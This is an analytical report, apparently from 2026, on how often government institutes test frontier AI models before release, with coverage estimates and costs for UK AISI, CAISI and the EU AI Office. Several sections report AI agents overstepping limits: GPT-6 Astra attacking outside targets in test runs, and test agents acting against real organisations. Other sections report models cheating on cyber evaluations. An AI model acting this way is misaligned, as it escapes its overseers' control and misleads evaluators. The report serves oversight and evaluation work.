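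This makes it harder to settle the number of releases as well as the number of tests. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental versions. On that reading, the government could test two models in a year, skip 20 and still meet its target. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework in August but had not yet published it, so outsiders can't tell which releases the government means to cover.

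Without published findings, the public would also have little chance of noticing if political pressure changed the centre's results. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

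Security and commercial confidentiality are good reasons to withhold some results, but neither applies to a list of tested models and test dates, provided the government adds each model only after its launch. Such a list would be enough to calculate a coverage rate.

### The European Union and other institutes

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office can draw on legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

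These powers do not amount to a system of pre-release testing, because the Act doesn't make developers wait for an evaluation before launching a model. The AI Office may hear about a model well before launch, since the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its training passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Office can evaluate the model when documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Checking documents and investigating a risk both take time, and the developer could launch in the meantime. It is also unclear how far the Office could insist on testing a model that isn't yet on the European market, since the developer's main duties apply to models placed on that market.

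Most of the other institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not on the list, and Germany is included only as part of the EU.

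The network mainly works on testing methods. It completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul to compare tools and discuss the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. It has also run joint exercises in which several institutes try out the same tests. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released that July. A July 2025 exercise on agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and its stated purpose was to improve testing methods.

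Agreements between institutes also vary in what they cover. The April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States covered access to models and joint testing. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia covers best practice and research findings, and its work with the French research institute Inria, announced in February 2024, is about safety research. A June 2026 joint statement with Germany promised cooperation on making advanced AI safe and understanding its risks. An institute can take part in all of this without receiving an unreleased model.

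Membership of the network therefore doesn't show whether Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France or Australia tests models before release. Evidence of that would be an agreement with a developer, a published evaluation or a system card that names the institute. Until there is such evidence for a country, its number of pre-release tests should be recorded as unknown. Recording zero could understate worldwide coverage, and counting joint exercises on public models would overstate it.

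## Matching tests to releases, model by model

Between January and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI made at least 19 main launches. Public documents show that UK AISI tested three of them before release and CAISI tested two. They also show that UK AISI did not test one other launch. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest were tested, so the coverage rate for 2026 can only be given as a very wide range.

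### How to mark a launch

Everything a company released on one day counts here as one launch, and each launch is marked according to its most capable model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 count as one launch because Anthropic describes them as two configurations of the same model.

A launch is "tested" if a document shows that the institute tested the model before the public could use it, and "not tested" if a document shows that the institute did not. Otherwise it is "unknown", however likely a test may seem.

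GPT-5.5 is the easiest model to match to its tests. OpenAI's system card for it describes "pre-deployment testing" by UK AISI and CAISI. Each institute received a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber requests. UK AISI tested cyber skills and safeguards, while CAISI tested cyber skills and biology.

The same card includes UK AISI results for GPT-5.4, but they don't establish that the testing happened before release. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. UK AISI had therefore tested GPT-5.4 by late April. But the model came out on 5 March, according to *GPT-5.4 System Card*, and UK AISI could have tested it at any point in the seven weeks after that, so whether it was tested before release is unknown. The timing is equally unclear for GPT-5.3-Codex, which both institutes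 used as a comparison. The table leaves that model out because it is a specialised coding model.

Press reports also leave it unclear whether models were tested before release. Adevărul's *Modelele AI au încercat să păcălească sistemele de securitate*, which relays a story from *The Sun*, lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models UK AISI had tested by July, but doesn't say when it was tested. In August, *The Indian Express* reported that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which had already launched. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the paper that the versions tested "aren't available to the general public". This doesn't prove that the tests came before release, because institutes often test versions with the safeguards removed, which the public doesn't get even after launch.

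The other documented CAISI test is of Claude Opus 4.6. The biological evaluations in Anthropic's system card include a section called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI." Red teaming means trying to get dangerous help out of a model, and ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of safety precautions. The test counts as pre-release because Anthropic runs these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs at release.

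General statements about a company don't show whether a particular model was tested. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* lists Meta among the companies whose models UK AISI tests before wider deployment, but it names no Meta model. The agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI that NIST announced in May allow CAISI to test models before release, but they don't show that it tested Grok 4.6 when xAI released it in August.

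### Four awkward cases

**GPT-6 Astra.** This model counts as tested before release, although OpenAI released it on 3 September and UK AISI didn't publish its own account of the tests until 28 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the UK results, and its change log, which lists every revision since launch, doesn't mention adding them. UK AISI must therefore have had findings by launch day.

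The tests placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked simulated outside targets. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the work continued from before the launch until after it.

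The card describes alignment tests, so the "tested" mark doesn't show that UK AISI had also finished testing Astra's cyber or biological skills by 3 September. The mark for GPT-5.5 is based on cyber and safeguard tests.

**Claude Mythos 5.1.** This is the only clear "not tested" in the table. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". That rules out a British test before release, but not one by CAISI, which is in the US. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation.

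On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House's request to withhold models from UK AISI covered these launches. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. The Indian Express noted in October that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. UK AISI probably didn't test these models before release, but the mark stays "unknown" because anonymous sources describing a request are weaker evidence than the institute's own letter.

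A senior US official told *Politico* that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, some US agency has probably seen most of the models in the table. The official did not say whether that agency was CAISI.

**Gemini 4 Argon.** Google announced Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. On 12 October Narayan said UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Argon. If the announcement counts as the release, the evidence shows testing only after release. If public availability counts instead, UK AISI started in time as long as Google had not yet opened Argon to everyone. The Tribune's account supports this second reading because it describes the evaluations as taking place before a wider release. Argon is in the table but not in the main totals.

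UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and published the results, but Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. Because it had no public release, it does not affect the coverage rate.

### The 2026 table

| Launch | Release date (2026) | UK AISI test before release | CAISI test before release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | Unknown | Unknown | UK scores in the GPT-5.5 card from OpenAI, with no test date |
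| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Tested | Tested | System card from OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | UK test of Sol reported by The Indian Express, with no test date |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested | Unknown | System card from OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly withheld from UK AISI (Kelly) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Mid-November | Tested | Unknown | OpenAI's statement that UK AISI tested a pre-release Astra |
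| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Unknown | Tested | System card from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | UK test reported by Adevărul, with no test date |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Unknown | Unknown | UK test of Mythos reported by The Indian Express, with no test date |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Unknown | Unknown | None |
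| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Not tested | Unknown | UK AISI's letter, quoted by The Tribune |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly withheld from UK AISI (Kelly) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | Unknown | Unknown | None |
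| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Unknown | Unknown | None for this model |
| **xAI** | | | | |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Unknown | Unknown | None for this model |
| **Outside the totals** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted from 30 September | Under test by 12 October | Unknown | Narayan's speech, reported by The Indian Express |
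| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | April | Unknown | Unknown | UK results published in July by AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 16 June | Unknown | Unknown | UK results published in July by AISI; CAISI assessment after release |

The list leaves out some intermediate models, such as Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a launch with an unknown testing status would slightly reduce the lower bound and move the upper bound slightly closer to 100%.

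The two Chinese models are included for contrast. Their known tests appear to have taken place after release. Either model could also have been tested earlier, but neither institute has announced an agreement with either company.

### The coverage bounds

The formulas treat the unknowns in the two most extreme ways possible:

- Lower bound = tested ÷ all releases
- Upper bound = (tested + unknown) ÷ all releases

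The lower bound is the share of models tested if the institute tested none of the unknowns, and the upper bound is the share if it tested all of them. For UK AISI, the lower bound is 3 ÷ 19, or 16%, and the upper bound is (3 + 15) ÷ 19, or 95%. For CAISI, the bounds are 2 ÷ 19, or 11%, and (2 + 17) ÷ 19, or 100%.

| Developer | Launches | UK AISI | CAISI | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
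| OpenAI | 6 | 50–100% | 17–100% | 50–100% |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0–89% | 11–100% | 11–100% |
| Google | 2 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Meta | 1 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| xAI | 1 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| **All five** | **19** | **16–95%** | **11–100%** | **21–100%** |

The last column counts GPT-5.5 once, although both institutes tested it. That leaves four launches with a documented government test out of 19.

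For UK AISI, the gap between the bounds is 79 percentage points, which is the share of models whose testing status is unknown. The size of the gap depends on how much the institutes and developers disclose. If UK AISI tested twice as many models next year without anyone disclosing the extra tests, its lower bound wouldn't rise.

The differences between developers also mostly reflect differences in disclosure. OpenAI's lower bound for UK AISI is 50% and Anthropic's is zero, but this doesn't show that OpenAI shares its models more readily. UK AISI tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but neither counts towards Anthropic's lower bound because no published date shows that the testing happened before launch. Kelly describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model from which UK AISI was excluded. Taken literally, that means UK AISI had access to all six earlier Anthropic launches in the table.

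If UK AISI ran all its tests of uncertain date before release, the British lower bound rises to 7 out of 19, or 37%, with the addition of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If Kelly's remark also means that UK AISI tested every earlier Anthropic model before launch, that adds four more, for 11 out of 19, or 58%. This second assumption is hard to justify, because an institute can have access to a model and not test it, or get access only after launch.

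Treating both launches of 22 September as untested lowers the upper bound to 16 out of 19, or 84%. Counting Argon as a tested release would matter less, giving a range of 20% to 95%.

The true British rate is therefore probably well above 16%. A rate between a third and 60% seems more believable than either bound, but this is a judgement based on incomplete reports, and a list of test dates from UK AISI could easily overturn it.

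There is much less evidence about CAISI's testing. Both of its documented tests are among the seven launches before President Trump's order of 2 June, and none are among the 12 after it. CAISI could have stopped testing, but the drop fits better with the halt in publishing that followed the order. Transformer's observation that recent system cards cite UK AISI and not CAISI should also specify the period it covers, because OpenAI cited CAISI as recently as April.

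### Record-setting models only

An institute with limited time might sensibly skip some of these launches. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It reached similar conclusions in the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. If UK AISI skipped all three to spend longer on Mythos 5, its coverage rate would fall, even though that was probably the right choice.

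Counting only models that set a new overall record on the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this. There were four such records up to 13 August. GPT-6 Astra then set one with a score of 167, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat that in November, making at least six record-setting launches.

GPT-5.5 was probably one of the first four. If so, UK AISI tested at least two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Astra, and CAISI tested at least one.

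| Releases counted | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 launches | 16–95% | 11–100% |
| Six record-setting launches | 33–100% | 17–100% |

The lower bound for UK AISI doubles, as one would expect if the institute prioritizes the strongest models. But with only six launches, each one changes the share by 17 percentage points. Without GPT-5.5, the lower bounds fall to 17% for UK AISI and zero for CAISI. If GPT-6.2 Astra also set a record, the lower bound for UK AISI rises to 3 out of 7, or 43%.

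CAISI's lower bound also depends on the edition of the index. Epoch's July edition counts Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Fable 5, and using it would double the lower bound to 2 out of 6, even though CAISI had tested no more models.

UK AISI's upper bound is 100% only because Mythos 5.1 is not on the list. If Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1 turns out to have set a record two days before Astra, the upper bound falls to 6 out of 7, or 86%.

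### How this compares with late 2024

In late 2024, one page was enough to settle both marks for a model. AISI's posts on the joint tests of o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had "pre-deployment evaluation" in their titles and named both institutes in their summaries.

According to Raconteur, these two tests were still the only detailed performance tests of named models that UK AISI had published by January 2026, though it had evaluated 22 models without naming them. It has since published more results under the models' names. But the title and summary of its post on GPT-5.5 don't give the test's timing, and a reader has to find OpenAI's system card to learn that the test came before release.

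UK AISI's own posts on its three documented pre-release tests of 2026 also all came out after launch. Counting only tests whose findings the institute published before release would give it a total of zero, which would reflect its publishing schedule more than its testing.

### What a missing mention means

Much of the matching depends on system cards, but a card that doesn't mention an institute doesn't prove that there was no test. Sometimes the reader is looking at the wrong document. OpenAI published both a short summary and the full card on the day it launched Astra. The summary, *Safety overview* (2026), doesn't mention either institute, but the full card has a section on UK AISI's results. Anyone who read only the summary would have wrongly marked Astra as untested by UK AISI.

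Readers can just as easily credit a model with tests that were run on another model. On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card as an appendix. A search of that card for "UK AISI" finds results for Astra, which don't show that the institute tested Sol or Luna. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card has a similar limit because it covers the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

Anthropic introduces its cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as accounts of "pre-deployment evaluations". That phrase covers the tests Anthropic ran itself, so it isn't evidence that a government tested these models.

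A model may have been tested even if its full card never mentions an institute. The developer may have agreed to keep the test confidential, as federal testing under the June order requires. The institute may have finished too late for the card, or asked the developer to leave out sensitive findings. Since the arrangements are voluntary, a developer may also choose not to mention a test that went badly.

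When a developer usually gives details about outside testing, a missing mention is still weak evidence that no test took place. OpenAI gave each institute its own section in the GPT-5.5 card, and in the Astra card it credits UK AISI alongside private testers such as Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. If a later OpenAI card listed outside testers in the same detail but left out UK AISI, a UK AISI test would be less likely. The mark should still stay "unknown" until the developer or the institute says that no test took place, as UK AISI did for Mythos 5.1.

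## What one test takes in time, people and computing

A pre-release test can take from a few days to more than a month, depending on how closely the testers look. The most detailed public account of such testing, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), sets out three tiers of testing that differ in depth. The institute described the tiers as a work in progress.

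| Depth | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailor prompts and tools to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards, bring in some experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes study how much it helps human volunteers | Several weeks |

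When a result at one depth of testing is worrying or surprising, testers move on to the next. The models that most need testing therefore take the longest, and testing one of them could easily take more than a month.

These figures are two years old and measure elapsed time, not staff hours. UK AISI has not published how many people work on a test. It had more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024, and Transformer reported in July 2026 that it had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Neither figure shows how many staff hours a test takes, because the same people also do research and build new tests.

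### From first access to the final report

The first step is to get versions of the model with and without its usual refusals. UK AISI also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of examples). Within the institute, only people on a named list can see the work, and each pre-release exercise has a code name. UK AISI does not say how long these arrangements take.

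Staff then connect the model to their testing software and check that it can use the tools. They have no time to design tests then, so UK AISI writes and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the report, before the model arrives. In November 2024 AISI said that its test suites had taken thousands of hours to build. That work is spread over many models, but AISI has to do more of it whenever the old tasks become too easy for new models.

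The next step, elicitation, means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers try different prompts and settings, fine-tune the model, and give it extra software such as a file system or a way to retry after an error. They tune on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result. This step has no natural end, since there is always another prompt to try. If the model arrives late, testers can still produce a score, but it may understate what the model can do.

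Once the setup is ready, testers run the task suites. This step has the best public data on computing use and accounts for most of the recent growth in the size of tests.

Safeguard testing depends more on experts, who need more time when the safeguards are better. UK AISI found a 40-fold rise in expert effort between two models. Expert testing also covers less than automated testing, and the institute usually tries each scenario only once.

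The experts also have to review what the model did. A transcript records each step an AI agent took, and a round of automated tests at UK AISI produces thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 and found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a capable model look weak. At an assumed ten minutes each, one person would need 1,065 hours, or about 27 working weeks, to read them all.

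Scores can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score needs checking too.

The last step is to report to the developer, ideally early enough for it to fix problems before launch. UK AISI doesn't time this step separately, but a light test takes a few days to run and one to two weeks in total. Checking and reporting can therefore take as long as the testing.

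### Why better models need bigger tests

An agent reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers limit how many it may use, and it fails the task if it reaches the limit before finishing. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, found that evaluators needed to set high token limits to see what recent models could do on cyber tasks.

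The institute then tested the idea more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which used seven benchmarks and up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, six models attempted five benchmarks, with ten runs at each task. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and were told whether each answer was right in only five of the ten runs.

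| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
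| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains vary a lot between benchmarks. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the limit rose more than 600-fold, so an institute would waste money by raising every limit. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because evaluators already give models generous limits on those tests. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

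For the cyber tasks, the researchers used results from two existing evaluations with similar rules. Ten models attempted 71 short hacking challenges, five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit. According to AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens.

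A government that tests a model with too few tokens can badly underestimate what it can do. UK AISI often reports a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Running the 71 challenges five times each would use at most 0.9 billion tokens at the lower limit and 17.8 billion at the higher one. The real increase should be less than 20-fold, because an agent can stop once it has solved a task. At an assumed average price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, the larger run would cost at most $18,000 to $180,000. UK AISI has not published what it spent. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the institute's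 warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Testing is also likely to become more expensive. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a person, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the cyber horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, with a 2.5-million-token limit. At that pace, the longest tasks a model can manage become about six times longer in a year, and each attempt at one needs roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens. This projection is rough. Models may become more efficient and tokens may become cheaper, but the February estimate was probably too slow, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded it.

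More computers can shorten a test only up to a point. Testers can run many attempts at once, but each step within an attempt depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with the ten short runs. Replacing one long attempt with several short ones to save time can therefore change the result.

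The study probably still understates what the models can do, because it used one simple agent setup throughout and a determined attacker could build a better one for a particular task. The cyber agents did have the advantage of being told when they had succeeded, but that is fairly realistic, since hackers can usually see whether an attack has worked.

### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's network-attack exercises show what a large test involves and why the institute sometimes has to repeat one. In one exercise, The Last Ones, an agent has to complete 32 steps to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues set the limit at 100 million.

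Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI dates its first evaluation of the model to 13 April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts would use up to a billion tokens on a single task. The repeated attempts are worthwhile because a tester who gave GPT-5.5 only one or two would probably have concluded that it couldn't finish.

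At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower, a second exercise that simulates an industrial control system. In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both exercises. Anthropic had kept the same model name, so anyone relying on the April result would have missed the improvement.

The second test would have taken less preparation, since the exercises and software already existed. But the staff still had to run the attacks again and check the results.

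Once a model can finish an exercise, that exercise is of little use for measuring the next model. UK AISI then has to build a harder one and find out how the two compare. In July 2026 it was doing this with seven models and two simulated networks, which took 122 runs, all in preparation for later tests.

### What reusable software saves

Shared software saves staff from rebuilding much of this machinery for each model. UK AISI released its software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. Inspect gives agents their tools, runs the tasks and grades the answers. It can also summarise the earlier part of a long run when the text nears the limit of what the model can hold at once. McFadyen and colleagues used it to test six models on the same five benchmarks without writing a new agent for each.

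Other institutes and companies can also use Inspect and dozens of ready-made evaluations. This saves the most work when a test is close to an existing one, and much less for a classified biology test or a new simulated network.

Newer tools aim to reduce the computing and staff time that tests take. UK AISI's optstop ends a set of runs once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing where the result is still uncertain. Transect helps staff follow an agent's work and find the parts that need a closer look. In February 2026 the institute also described a method that automatically generates ways around the safeguards of the best-defended systems.

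UK AISI has not published how many hours any of these tools save. The tools probably save the most time on light tests, which are mostly automated already. People still have to decide whether a strange result points to a danger or a fault in the test, and to check the automatic graders, which the institute calibrates against human experts' scores. In 2024 the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

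### The cost of containment

Testers also need to keep a model from doing harm during the test, and this required many more resources in 2026. On 28 July, UK AISI discovered that its test agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, said this happened in 10 of the 122 runs and that investigators found no resulting real-world harm. As usual in its cyber tests, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

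Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then halted its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it could improve security. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, AISI said that most evaluation activity could resume that week. If the halt began on the day of the discovery, it lasted about nine weeks.

UK AISI halted only some of its testing and continued its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra. The halt may help explain why OpenAI's system card for the model has no UK cyber results, though neither organisation has said so.

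Before resuming, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of each evaluation, and reassessed the design of its tests. Several of its teams worked on this, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI gives no figure for the staff time.

Some of the work will recur with every test. Staff now have to justify internet access case by case and check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. Agents had used the internet partly to download tools, so someone has to install those tools before an offline test.

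Developers have added their own requirements. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing after its models hacked into other systems during evaluations in a third party's environment. Dey reported on 31 August, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, that outside organisations testing models with reduced cyber safeguards must now use isolated computers, with no internet access by default, and watch the model throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that testers must first have the model look for flaws in the environment that contains it, under close human supervision. These checks are sensible, but they take up time in an access window that may last only a few weeks.

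### How many tests a team can run in a year

A simple formula turns the length of a test into a yearly capacity:

Tests per year = teams × working weeks per year ÷ team-weeks per test

A team here means a group that can carry out the whole test, and a team-week is one week of that group's work. This matters when using the published durations. If a cyber team and a biology team each work on a model for two weeks, the test lasts two calendar weeks but takes more than two weeks of specialist labour.

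Suppose, for illustration, that an institute has two teams working all 52 weeks of the year, each test takes three team-weeks, and developers make 25 releases a year. The institute can then run 2 × 52 ÷ 3, or about 35, tests a year, which is more than enough to test each release once.

The formula overestimates the total, since people take holidays and spend time building tests. With 46 working weeks, the total falls to about 31. A nine-week halt to all testing would reduce the original 35 to about 29.

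Up to late 2025, UK AISI tested models at a rate of at least 15 a year, less than half the rate in the example. Its tests may take longer than three team-weeks, its staff may spend much of the year on other work, or it may have received too few models to fill the time. The public figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

The yearly average also doesn't show how releases cluster. The table of 2026 launches lists five for September, but it merges models released together and omits Gemini 4 Argon and some intermediate models. A fuller count gives nine releases by the five American developers that month. At three team-weeks per test, testing all nine would take 27 team-weeks, or about 13.5 weeks for two teams. If they started at the beginning of September, they would finish in December.

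The fuller way of counting would also push the yearly total above 25. But there would be a backlog under either count, because even the five merged launches would keep two teams busy for seven and a half weeks.

The institute would need about seven teams to test all nine models in 30 days, the length of the American access window, if teams can share the work on a model. If each test has to stay with one team, it would need nine, because no team can finish two three-week tests in that time. Seven teams could run about 121 tests a year, so pre-release tests of 25 models would take roughly a fifth of their time. They could spend the rest on research, building new exercises or testing released models, but the institute would have to employ them all year to have them in September.

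These results depend heavily on the depth of the test:

| Team-weeks per test | Tests per year with two teams | Weeks for two teams to clear nine releases | Teams needed to clear nine in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 52 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 35 | 13.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 17 | 27 | 13 |

The last two columns assume that teams can share tests freely. A light test takes roughly one team-week, so two teams could test almost all of September's releases in a month. If each test took six team-weeks, the same two teams couldn't keep up with 25 releases a year, even if developers spaced them evenly.

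An institute can also test some models more deeply than others, as UK AISI's tiers suggest. If it gave all nine September models a one-week light test and then spent five more team-weeks on each of the two most worrying, the total would be 19 team-weeks, compared with 54 for a deep test of every model. Five teams could supply 19 team-weeks in 30 days, but the two deep tests would still take six weeks from start to finish unless several teams could work on the same model at once.

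## Whether more money and staff would close the gap

An institute with seven teams instead of two could have tested all nine of September's releases within a month, so more money and staff look like the obvious remedy. In the United States, members of both parties, the White House science adviser and OpenAI have argued that CAISI should have more resources.

### The case for a larger budget

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the most detailed version of this case in May 2026. It estimated the staff and computing needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI. It concluded that CAISI, which had about $15 million a year, needed $26 million for a basic version of the job and $84 million for all of it.

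The argument rests largely on how much labour a good test takes. Testers have to find the setup that brings out a model's best performance, then read its output. A small team can do this for only a few models, and the government may not learn about the others until they are in use.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the main CAISI bills, has called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told him at a hearing that "CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources". NIST also asked Congress for more money, citing "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre.

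The leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute don't make the same complaint in public. The institute describes itself as "backed with the resources we need to move fast", though an organisation trying to recruit would be unlikely to advertise a shortage.

IFP's $84 million would cover more than testing models. Only $13.7 million is for running evaluations and monitoring the field, excluding overheads and computing, and another $24.6 million is for developing evaluations and standards. IFP thinks the $26 million version of CAISI could run its core tests on new American and foreign models. Most of the other $58 million would pay for more thorough and frequent tests, standards, diplomacy and work with industry.

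The estimate for testing may still be too low. IFP assumes that a set of tests can last for years before it needs a major update, so the people who built it would be free to run it. UK AISI's network exercises became outdated much sooner, and by July 2026 the institute was already preparing harder ones.

IFP also cites a problem that more staff at CAISI wouldn't have fixed. It notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

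### The two budgets side by side

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million, or about $88 million | Up to $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Longer-term or requested funding | £240 million over several years | $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff by March 2026 | No separate figure; 93 posts in all of NIST's AI work |
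| Computing | Priority access to a public programme worth over £1.5 billion | No separate figure |
| Average output | At least 15 models a year to October 2025 | About 24 evaluations a year to May 2026 |

The dollar figure for the UK assumes an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. The British financial year runs from April to March and the American one from October to September, so the two countries' figures for "2026" cover different months. The £66 million dates from before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The £240 million would average £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four, so it could mean a rise or a slight cut.

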